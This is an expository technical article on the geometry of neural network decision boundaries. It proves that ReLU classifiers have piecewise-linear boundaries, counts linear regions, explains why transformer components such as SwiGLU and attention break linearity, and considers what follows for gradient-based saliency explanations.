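# Are the Decision Boundaries of Large Neural Networks Piecewise Linear, and What Follows for Gradient-Based Explanations?

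## Decision boundaries, gradients and saliency maps

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "whale" or "turtle" for a photograph. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assigned class changes. For a neural network that classifies images, the boundary is a surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value, often tens of thousands of them, so nobody can inspect it whole. People who attack classifiers or try to explain single decisions instead use local information, mainly derivatives of the network's output at one input. They often describe the boundary as piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of flat pieces. This is provably true for networks built from one common kind of unit but generally false for today's language models. Even where it is true, it doesn't establish how much a derivative at one input reveals about the boundary.

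### From an input to a predicted class

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe a deep network as a sequence of layers, each of which applies a linear transformation and then a nonlinear function to each resulting number. The transformation is normally affine, meaning that each output has the form w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching feature and b is an added constant called the bias. Researchers mostly write "linear" for affine and "piecewise linear" for piecewise affine. The nonlinear function is called the activation function. A very common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without activation functions, a network of any depth would compute only an affine function, because an affine function of an affine function is also affine.

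The last layer produces one number per class, the logit f_i(x) of class i, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A language model works the same way. The classes are the tokens in its vocabulary (words and word fragments), and the answer is the next token.

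The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs at which their logits are equal and at least as high as every other logit. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) give only the first condition, f_i − f_j = 0, which is enough for two classes. With more classes, the second condition is also needed. For example, at an input with logits 5, 1 and 1, the last two classes tie, but the network predicts the first class there and at all nearby inputs, so no boundary passes through that input. The softmax does not move the boundary, because it applies an increasing function, the exponential, to every logit and divides the results by the same sum, which preserves their order and any ties.

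The score difference g(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) is positive where class i scores higher than class j and zero where they tie. The gradient of g, its vector of derivatives with respect to the input features, is perpendicular to the boundary at any boundary point where it exists and is nonzero. This is because a small step along the boundary leaves g at zero, so the gradient has no component in that direction.

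A single logit has no such tie to the boundary, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) explain in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input, say 100·x1, to every logit changes no probabilities, because the softmax cancels it. But it adds 100 to the first entry of each logit's gradient, so an explanation based on one logit would make x1 look overwhelmingly important. The gradient of the score difference does not change, because the added function cancels in the subtraction. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own", but grant that they look highly structured in ordinarily trained networks, which calls for some other explanation.

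Two later proposals also use such differences. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explains why a model predicted one token instead of a named alternative by taking gradients of the difference between their scores. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a method for image classifiers, subtracts a summary of the other classes' logits from the chosen class's logit. The summary can be, for example, their mean or the logarithm of their summed exponentials (log-sum-exp). This equals the score difference when there are only two classes, but with more classes its zero need not mark a decision boundary. The log-sum-exp version is zero where the chosen class has probability 0.5, although a class can win with probability 0.4. Describing the boundary with a particular rival requires the difference between the chosen class's score and that rival's score.

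### The linear case

Suppose g is affine, so that g(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is then the hyperplane where w·x + b = 0, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input. It is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The gradient of g is w at every input, and w is also the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane.

The distance from an input to the boundary follows in two steps. Moving by r changes g by w·r, which can be no larger in size than ‖w‖ ‖r‖, the product of the two lengths. To bring g to zero the step must therefore have length at least |g(x)| / ‖w‖, and a step straight along w, towards the boundary, achieves exactly that. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, an attack on image classifiers, give the step in closed form:

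r = −(g(x) / ‖w‖²) w

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), then g(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖ = 5, so the distance from x to the boundary is 20 / 5 = 4. The shortest step there is −(20/25)·(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and leads to (0.6, 0.8), where g = 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

"Shortest" here means straight-line length. Many attacks on image classifiers instead measure the size of a change by the largest change to any one feature. By that measure, the distance is |g(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 20/7 or about 2.86. The best step then lowers both features by that same amount, and its direction depends only on the signs of w. So even for a linear model, the nearest change of class depends on how we measure distance.

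With several classes and affine logits, each class's region is a convex polyhedron, and an input's distance to the decision boundary is its distance to the nearest face. To find it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the gap between the highest logit and each other logit by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and take the smallest result. The nearest face may not be the boundary with the class that has the second-highest logit. Suppose that class's logit is 2 below the highest and the weight difference has length 1, so the boundary with it is at distance 2. A third class whose logit is 3 below the highest, with a weight difference of length 3, has a boundary at distance 1.

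### Gradients as explanations

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a network's output with respect to each input feature. It has been used to explain single decisions since at least 2009, when Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues took the gradient of the predicted probability in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. The sign of each entry shows whether the prediction rises or falls when that feature increases slightly, the entry's size shows how strongly, and the whole vector points in the direction of steepest increase.

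One of their examples shows why local explanations appealed to them. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to separate *versicolor* irises from two other species using four measurements of each flower. Such a classifier has no useful gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and differentiated that. The resulting gradients pointed in opposite directions for the two species that shared a class, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every flower, so it could not have produced these opposite gradients.

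For two classes, the gradient of the probability points in the same direction as the gradient of the score difference g, but their lengths are very different. The probability is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), so its gradient is p(1 − p) times that of g. At the worked input, where g = 20, that factor is about two billionths. A confident prediction has a tiny probability gradient whatever the weights are, which is a practical reason to differentiate scores.

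Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image classifiers and called the result a saliency map. In a linear score, w·x + b, the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is highly nonlinear, so they approximated it with its first-order Taylor expansion, the affine function that matches the network's value and gradient at the given image, and used that function's weights. The map shows the largest absolute gradient across the colour channels at each pixel, and computing it takes one backward pass. The maps helped locate objects. With no bounding boxes in training, the method had a 46.4% top-5 error in a 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with boxes. This is evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but it does not test whether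 the affine approximation describes the network away from the image.

A third quantity, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use two investments to show that it can rank features differently from the gradient. Let the final capital be 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. Gradient × input is ($105,000, $10,000), so the first investment accounts for most of the final $115,000. Absolute-value saliency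 maps would also hide whether a feature counts for or against the outcome, which is why Ancona and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

In the linear model, the vector w = (3, 4) supports all of these readings. It gives the sensitivity to each feature, 3 and 4, for changes of any size. It also gives the direction of the nearest change of class, in straight-line distance. Multiplied by the input, feature by feature, it gives contributions of 9 and 16, which together with the constant −5 make up the score of 20. The constant belongs to no feature, but one can absorb it by measuring from a point on the boundary instead of from zero, as Samek and colleagues do in their general account. Measured from (0.6, 0.8), the contributions are 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 and 4 × 3.2 = 12.8, which sum to 20. Each contribution is a fifth smaller than before, although neither the model nor the input has changed,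 so a contribution is always relative to a reference point, even in a linear model. With that caveat, gradients explain a linear model as well as they can explain any model. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, even call the boundary normal the only faithful explanation of a linear classifier's decision.

### What carries over when the model is not linear

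Where a derivative exists, it is by definition the rate of change for very small changes in the input, so the sensitivity reading is correct in that narrow sense. The other readings can be completely wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example of a small network with two inputs and one ReLU, whose output is 0.5 at (0, 0) and 0.1 at (−1, −1). At (−1, −1) the ReLU is off and both derivatives are zero, so gradient × input assigns zero to both features, although changing them together from 0 to −1 lowered the output by 0.4.

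Gradient × input contributions can sum to the output and still misstate the effect of removing a feature. Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists them as summing to the output only for linear functions, which is slightly too strict. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by any positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. Differentiating that relation shows that the contributions sum exactly to the output wherever the gradient exists. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 1) outputs 2, and the contributions are 3 and −1, which sum to 2. Yet setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2, not 3. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the scores of every group of features match the effect of deleting that group only if the model behaves linearly on the task.

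How much a single gradient reveals about a function depends on what is already known about that function. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on a random sample of inputs more than the prediction at the explained input already does. If the function is known to be affine, its value and gradient at one input determine it everywhere. If it is only known to be differentiable and within some small error of an affine function, the gradient is completely uninformative. For example, x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of the line x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Gradients become informative again when they are bounded and cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Piecewise linearity alone is not enough, because a piecewise-linear function can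 zigzag in the same way on arbitrarily small pieces.

So the question is which of the linear readings hold for a real network, and over what distance. The phrase "piecewise linear" tends to blur it, because writers use it for four different claims:

- Exact piecewise linearity means that the input space divides into regions, on each of which the network computes a single affine function.
- Approximation by flat pieces means that some piecewise-linear function stays within a stated error of the network over a stated range of inputs.
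- Local near-linearity means that the input gradient changes little, relative to its size, over a stated distance from a given input.
- An exact linear decomposition at one input is a set of coefficients, computed for that input alone, that reproduces the network's output exactly when multiplied by the input's features.

Exact piecewise linearity, near-linearity over a useful distance, and an exact linear decomposition at one input are different properties, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. A piecewise linear network can have regions so small that its gradient changes completely over any distance of interest, while a smooth network with no exactly linear region can be nearly linear over a useful distance. The decomposition at one input is the easiest to over-interpret, because its coefficients can differ from the gradient. For example, x² is x·x, and fixing one factor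 at 3 gives 3·x. At x = 3 this gives the correct output of 9, but the derivative of x² there is 6, so using the coefficient 3 to predict the effect of a small change would give only about half the actual change.

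## Why the decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces

A ReLU unit is on when the number it receives is positive and off otherwise. In both states its output is a linear function of that number, so a ReLU network is nonlinear only because different inputs turn different units on. Across inputs that turn on the same units, the network computes a single affine function, so the part of the decision boundary that lies among those inputs is flat.

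### The proof

Let h_l be the output of layer l, with h_0 = x. Each layer computes z_l = W_l h_{l−1} + b_l and then h_l = ReLU(z_l). The exception is the last layer, L, which has no ReLU, so z_L holds the logits. We choose any input and consider all inputs that share its activation pattern, which is the list of which units are on and which are off.

On these inputs, the ReLUs of layer l always keep the same entries of z_l and set the same others to zero. This amounts to multiplying by a fixed diagonal matrix D_l, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Every layer is therefore affine, and so is their composition, the whole network. Its logits are Wx + b, where

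W = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ··· D_1 W_1

and b collects the biases, each multiplied by the matrices of the layers after it.

The inputs that share the pattern also form a convex polyhedron, because they are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities, one per unit. A first-layer unit is on where w·x + b > 0, which is one side of a hyperplane. Among inputs that share the same first-layer pattern, each second-layer unit receives an affine function of x, so the condition for it to be on is again a linear inequality in x. The same holds for every later layer. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) carry out this induction in full in *AffineLens*. They restrict the inputs to a bounded box, such as the range of allowed pixel values, which makes every polyhedron a bounded polytope.

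Inside one polyhedron, the score difference between classes i and j is

g(x) = (w_i − w_j)·x + (b_i − b_j),

where w_i is row i of W. If the two rows differ, g is zero on a hyperplane, and the part of that hyperplane inside the polyhedron is a flat boundary piece. With more than two classes, the condition that no other logit is higher adds more linear inequalities, which can trim the piece but cannot curve it. The whole boundary is the union of these pieces over all polyhedra, as Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, state in a theorem for two-class networks. There are finitely many pieces, because N hidden units have at most 2^N activation patterns.

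Pieces in neighbouring polyhedra also join up. ReLU is continuous, so the affine functions on the two sides of a shared face agree on that face. A boundary that reaches the face therefore continues on the other side, possibly in a new direction.

The decision boundary is a thin surface except where two classes have the same weights and the same constant throughout a region. Their logits then tie everywhere in that region, so the set where g = 0 contains all of it. For example, g(x) = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) is zero wherever both features are negative. Random output biases rule out such ties with probability one, but a network without output biases has a tie wherever all the units of its last hidden layer are off, because every logit is then zero.

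### Which components preserve the result

The proof needs each component to be affine, or to be affine once we fix a finite number of choices that depend on linear inequalities. Many common components qualify:

- Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of zeroing them, so that slope replaces the 0 in D_l.
- Max-pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. For a fixed winner it just selects one value, and the conditions for that value to win are linear inequalities.
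- Convolution is an affine layer whose matrix is mostly zeros and repeats the same weights at every position.
- A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, and a sum of affine functions is affine.
- Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit by a mean and a variance. During training these depend on the other inputs in the batch, but at inference they are constants, so the operation is affine.

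Standard image classifiers such as VGG and the ReLU versions of ResNet consist entirely of piecewise linear components, so their decision boundaries are exactly piecewise linear, however large the network. Current language models use smooth activation functions and attention layers, which are not piecewise linear.

### A worked example with two inputs

The classifier g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) predicts class A where g is positive and class B where g is negative. It has two hidden units and therefore four activation patterns.

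| Units on | Inputs | g(x) | Gradient of g | Boundary piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | 2 − x1 − x2 | (−1, −1) | Segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2) |
| First only | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 2 − x1 | (−1, 0) | Ray x1 = 2 |
| Second only | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0 | 2 − x2 | (0, −1) | Ray x2 = 2 |
| Neither | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | (0, 0) | None |

The boundary runs up along x1 = 2 to (2, 0), turns by 45 degrees, runs diagonally to (0, 2), turns by 45 degrees again and continues left along x2 = 2. Where both units are off, g is constant and its gradient is zero. This includes the origin, although the boundary point (1, 1) is only about 1.41 away.

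Both bends lie where a unit switches. When one unit switches, the gradient of g changes by a multiple of that unit's gradient, and the multiple is the combined weight of the active paths from the unit to the output. At (2, 0) the second unit turns on. Its gradient is (0, 1) and its output weight is −1, so the gradient of g changes by (0, −1), from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1). In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) use this relation to distinguish a unit switching from a kink, a point where the slope of the output changes. If every path from the switching unit to the output passes through a unit that is off, the switch produces no kink and the boundary stays straight there.

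In deeper networks, the surfaces along which units switch are themselves bent, as Gaines and Bi (2026) describe in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. A first-layer unit switches along a hyperplane. A second-layer unit switches where a piecewise-linear function of the input is zero, and this surface bends wherever it crosses the hyperplane of a first-layer unit that feeds into it. The surface can also intersect itself or consist of separate parts. The decision boundary between two classes is also a surface of this type, because g combines the outputs of the last hidden layer as another unit would.

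Gaines and Bi also proved that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of input features. This limit does not depend on the network's width or depth. In the two-input example, the limit is four, and each region has two neighbours. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the limit is 1,568. Crossing into any neighbour switches a single unit.

### How many regions are possible

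A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. Researchers count regions in different ways, because neighbouring activation patterns can share an affine function. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, some of which count activation patterns while others count pieces of the function. For one network with six hidden units, the number of regions ranges from three to seven depending on the definition. These differences matter when comparing exact counts between papers, but they are small compared with the differences that changing the weights can produce.

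In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Twelve units therefore give at most 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 regions, far fewer than the 2^12 = 4,096 conceivable on/off patterns.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how depth gets past this limit. Their idea is to use early layers to fold the input space. For example, two units can compute

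t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The inputs 0.3 and 1.7 both give 0.3. Whatever the later layers compute from values between 0 and 1 therefore appears twice in the input space, the second time as a mirror image.

With two inputs, a layer of four units can fold the input space once along each axis, so that four squares map onto one. A second layer of four units can fold that square in the same way, so that 16 squares map onto one. A third layer of four units can cut the remaining square into 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 parts, each of which appears 16 times in the input space. Three hidden layers of four units can therefore produce at least 16 × 11 = 176 regions, compared with at most 79 for the same twelve units in one layer. By the same calculation, ten layers of four units can produce at least 2,883,584 regions,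 while one layer of 40 units can produce at most 821.

These results are for the weights that give the most regions. Setting all the weights to zero leaves a single region, so you can tell little from the architecture alone about how many regions a particular network has. Montúfar and colleagues note that small enough changes to the weights preserve all the regions, so high counts do not require one exact setting. But the changes may have to be tiny. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took a network with only 3n + 4 units whose output is a sawtooth with 2^n teeth. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, most of this structure disappeared.

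### How many regions networks usually have

Hanin and Rolnick proved that when the weights are random, as at the start of training, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of units and does not multiply from layer to layer. Their intuition is that, under a sensible initialisation, the value a unit receives does not oscillate much as the input moves along the line. It therefore crosses zero only a few times, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of regions.

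The theorem requires that the biases be random and not too concentrated on particular values, and that the gradients of the units have bounded average size. For ReLU networks with standard initialisation, the upper bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the layers. This factor stays moderate when the layers are wide, but the proof does not rule out much faster growth in networks that are far deeper than they are wide.

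Özkan and Hirsch later calculated the constant of proportionality for random Gaussian weights, with the depth fixed and the widths growing. With the usual ReLU initialisation, their formula gives an average of one kink per unit over a very long line, in every layer. On the interval from −1 to 1, with a bias variance of 1, it gives about 0.61 kinks per unit in the first layer, 0.50 in the second and 0.44 in the third. Units in deeper layers therefore add slightly fewer kinks on this interval than those in the first, whereas the folding construction would suggest that they add more.

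This agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's measurements. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and counted the exact number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image. At initialisation, the number of regions was very close to the number of units. During 20 epochs of training it fell slightly, rose again and stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value, while test accuracy reached 95–98%. The 2026 paper *Expressivity Saturation* uses an upper bound for regions along a line equal to the product of (width + 1) over the hidden layers. For three layers of 64 units, this bound is 65³ = 274,625, whereas one region per unit gives 192.

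A network can have many regions overall even if a line crosses few of them. In a plane through three training images, Hanin and Rolnick found about 40,000 regions for a network with three layers of 64 units, roughly the square of the number of units. In the full 784-dimensional input space, the first layer alone creates 2^64 regions, or about 1.8 × 10^19, because with 64 hyperplanes in general position, every combination of sides has its own region. The linear result is still useful because adversarial attacks and explanations usually concern a path from one input to another, and a path crosses only a tiny fraction of these regions.

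Hanin and Rolnick also measured how close inputs are to the edge of their region. Within a region, each unit's value before its ReLU, z, is an affine function of the input, so the distance formula for a linear classifier applies to each unit. The distance to the nearest edge is the smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all units. On average this distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units, though individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude. The affine function a network computes around an input therefore tends to hold exactly over a shorter distance in larger networks.

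Training can increase the number of regions. Wei and colleagues trained small networks on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, and the counts rose for thousands of epochs. In the smallest network without skip connections, the count rose from 1,701 after 100 epochs to 3,518 after 5,000. In the largest network with skip connections, it rose from 5,658 to 21,263. These networks had only two inputs and were trained for much longer than those on MNIST, so the results do not contradict Hanin and Rolnick's measurements, but they limit how far those measurements generalise.

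Averages also may not show where the regions are concentrated. Özkan and Hirsch trained networks on a dataset of breast tumours and counted how often units switched along straight segments between held-out data points. After training, units switched less often between points of the same class and more often between points of different classes. A segment between two inputs that the network assigns to different classes has to cross the decision boundary, so this is evidence that training moves complexity towards the boundary. Similarly, Humayun and colleagues found that in a network trained to represent the surface of a three-dimensional shape, many units in the deeper layers switched close to the learned surface. So even if a typical input is far from any kink, an input near the boundary may not be.

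### Regions of the function and pieces of the boundary

Most regions contain no part of the decision boundary. A region with a single activation pattern is convex, and the difference between any two class scores is affine within it. It therefore contains at most one boundary piece between two given classes, and none if one class has the highest score throughout. The two-input example has four regions and three pieces. In a larger network, regions outnumber pieces by much more.

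Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, developed a way to count both. They write the network as the difference of two convex functions, each of which is the maximum of a list of affine functions, and find where the two maxima are equal. In the two-input example,

g(x) = 2 − max(0, x1, x2, x1 + x2),

so the boundary is the set where the maximum equals 2. The term 0 never reaches 2, and each of the other three terms contributes one piece.

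They trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units to separate two spirals in the plane. They tried ordinary training, training with random noise added to the inputs, and adversarial training, which uses inputs altered on purpose to cause errors. The table below gives their counts, averaged over ten runs. The share in the fourth column is the ratio of the two averages.

| Network | Boundary pieces | Regions | Pieces per region | Test accuracy |
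|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 2,432 | 4% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary training | 377 | 1,915 | 20% | 93.6% |
| Training with noise | 272 | 1,493 | 18% | 99.2% |
| Adversarial training | 259 | 1,241 | 21% | 99.4% |

Ordinary training made the boundary about four times as complex while the function as a whole became simpler, so the total number of regions is a poor guide to the boundary's complexity. The pattern was the same but weaker on an easier task with nine clusters of points, where the average number of boundary pieces rose from 29 to 43 as the number of regions fell from 290 to 190. Both counts typically rose, fell and then levelled off, but the number of boundary pieces peaked later and took longer to settle.

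Piwek and colleagues argue that the number of boundary pieces measures a classifier's complexity better than the total number of linear regions, partly because networks that resist noise have fewer boundary pieces. The spiral results only partly support this. Adversarial training reduced the boundary pieces by 31% compared with ordinary training, but it reduced the regions by 35%, so the number of regions tracks robustness just as well in this comparison. The adversarially trained networks were also more accurate, and an ordinary network that misses part of the spiral may have extra pieces simply because its boundary is wrong.

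The count also ignores the length and arrangement of the pieces, a limitation the authors acknowledge. A boundary with 1,000 almost parallel pieces can be nearly flat, while a boundary with two pieces can bend at a right angle. How good a linear approximation is near a given input depends on how far apart and how sharp the bends are, so a large number of regions or pieces does not show that the approximation is bad there.

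### How far exact computation reaches

Piwek and colleagues' method is practical only for small networks with few inputs, because the lists of affine functions grow too quickly. SplineCam avoids much of this computation by restricting the inputs to a polygon in a two-dimensional plane, such as a plane through three images. Within the polygon, first-layer units switch on or off along straight lines. SplineCam cuts the polygon along those lines and calculates the affine function on each part. It uses these functions to find the lines along which second-layer units switch, then cuts again. After the last hidden layer, it draws the line where the logits tie in each region. This gives the exact decision boundary within the polygon, up to rounding error.

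Humayun and colleagues report that this took 134 seconds for 132,000 regions in a network with one layer of 1,000 units. Finding 1,000 regions in VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, took about seven minutes. They also found that, on the same plane through MNIST, a fully connected network had 318 regions and a convolutional network with fewer parameters had 8,814. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions, with a separate ReLU at each, so the number of parameters is a bad proxy for the number of regions.

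A planar slice shows the decision boundary exactly, but only within that plane. An image with 784 pixels can also vary in 782 other independent directions, and the nearest point on the boundary will generally lie outside any plane chosen in advance. A boundary that looks distant and straight in the slice can be close, or sharply bent, in another direction.

AffineLens is not limited to planes. It works through the network layer by layer, starting from one region and solving linear programs to find neighbouring regions until none are left. For a single layer of 64 units, it found 742 regions in a two-dimensional box and 2,149,855 in a five-dimensional one. These are about 36% and 26% of the maximum that 64 hyperplanes allow, so the growth comes mainly from the dimension rather than from any unusual arrangement of the units. Wei and colleagues attempted full enumeration for at most five inputs.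 For image classifiers they used two-dimensional views, and they name the rapid growth in the number of regions as the main obstacle to scaling up.

Better software is unlikely to remove this obstacle in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If regions are pieces of the function and not activation patterns, even deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard. With three hidden layers, it is NP-hard to estimate the number of regions to within a factor of 2^n, where n is the number of inputs.

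The proof for two hidden layers turns a logical formula with n variables into a network with n inputs. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one region. If some assignment does, the output has a small bump of known height near the corresponding input. Deciding whether the network has a second region therefore also settles whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Subtracting half the bump's height from the output gives a score difference between two classes, which have a boundary exactly when the formula can be satisfied. It is therefore NP-hard even to decide whether a two-class ReLU network has a decision boundary.

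These results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are artificial. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that faster methods might exist for networks trained by gradient descent, because such networks seem to have fewer regions than the maximum. Nobody has shown that these methods could map the full boundary of a large image classifier.

A single region is much easier to handle. One forward pass gives the activation pattern of an input, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the score difference, which is the exact weight vector w_i − w_j for the whole region. A linear program can then determine whether the hyperplane g = 0 passes through that region. Finding the exact local affine function for one image therefore takes little computation, even for a very large ReLU classifier, but finding how the regions are arranged between that image and the nearest change of class takes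 a lot.

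## Language models and other networks with smooth components

The proof for ReLU networks depends on every component becoming affine once we know which units are on. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have several components that never become affine in this way. A transformer first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it works on, and a normalisation step usually rescales the vectors before they enter a block. After the last layer, an affine map turns the vector at the final position into one logit per token in the vocabulary.

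Real texts use only the embeddings in the model's vocabulary, but the network can compute logits for any vectors of the right length, so its decision boundary has a shape in the continuous embedding space. Gradient-based explanations of text are computed from derivatives in that same space.

### Activation functions and gates

Two smooth activation functions have largely replaced ReLU in language models:

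GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Swish_β(z) = z / (1 + exp(−βz))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Swish with β = 1 is also called SiLU. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, and SiLU never by more than 0.28, but both bend gradually and no stretch of either curve is exactly straight. As *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes, Swish behaves like ReLU when β is large. The largest gap between Swish and ReLU shrinks in proportion to 1/β, and larger incoming weights have the same effect as a larger β. So how nearly linear a smooth unit is depends on its trained weights and its inputs.

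Most current models also use gated units. A gated unit computes two affine functions of its input, passes one of them through an activation function and multiplies the results. With SiLU as the activation function this is SwiGLU, and with GELU it is GeGLU. A whole SwiGLU feed-forward block computes

W_down [ (W_up x) ⊙ SiLU(W_gate x) ],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The multiplication would rule out exact piecewise linearity even if the gate were a ReLU. When the unit is on, the product ReLU(Gx + g)·(Ux + u) expands to GUx² + (gU + Gu)x + gu (Queiruga, 2026, *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*). In the simplest case, ReLU(x)·x equals x² for positive x and 0 otherwise. Such a unit is piecewise quadratic, so it can produce curved boundary pieces.

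We can see the effect by putting ReLU gates into the two-input example:

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1)·x1 − ReLU(x2)·x2

Where both features are positive, the boundary is now x1² + x2² = 2, a quarter of a circle. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is (−1, −1) and g = 1.5, so the formula for a linear classifier gives a distance to the boundary of 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. The true distance is 0.71. The original example has the same gradient and true distance at this input, but there g = 1 and the formula is exact.

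SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated unit, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, describes it as the replacement for GELU in open-weight models. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026). Nvidia's Nemotron-3 architecture instead uses squared ReLU, max(0, z)², which is zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, but quadratic for positive ones. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares squared ReLU with SwiGLU in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and recommends SwiGLU, whose advantage in training loss grew to 1%.

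Many of these models also contain discrete switches. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. The OLMoE-style model in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) has 64 SwiGLU experts per layer and uses the eight with the highest router scores. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which every feed-forward layer is a mixture-of-experts layer. The switches divide the input space into regions, but the function on each region is still curved. They also make the output jump, because when two experts tie for eighth place, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other, and the two generally give different outputs. If the jump takes the logit difference between two tokens from positive to negative, the predicted token can change without the logits ever being equal, so a boundary defined by equal logits misses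 that change.

### Attention and normalisation

An attention block computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each position by multiplying the vector there by three weight matrices. The output at position i is a weighted sum of the values, Σ_s π_s v_s. Apart from a constant scaling of the scores, the weights are

π_s = exp(q_i·k_s) / Σ_t exp(q_i·k_t).

The block would be linear if the weights π_s were constant, but they depend on the input through both the query and the keys, and they multiply values that also depend on the input.

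Suppose a position holds a single number x, which is also its query, key and value, and the only other position has a key and value of 0. The attention weight on x is then 1/(1 + exp(−x²)), and the output is x times that weight. At x = 1, the weight and the output are both 0.731. If the weight were held fixed, the output would rise by 0.731 per unit of x. The true derivative is 1.124, because increasing x also increases the weight. Some explanation methods deliberately hold the weights fixed, so their coefficients are not derivatives of the model.

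Newer attention designs do not restore linearity. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash combine sparse attention, which reads only selected positions, with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. "Linear" here means that computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. In its simplest form, linear attention drops the exponentials and outputs Σ_s (q_i·k_s) v_s. Each term is a product of three linear functions of the input, so the output is cubic.

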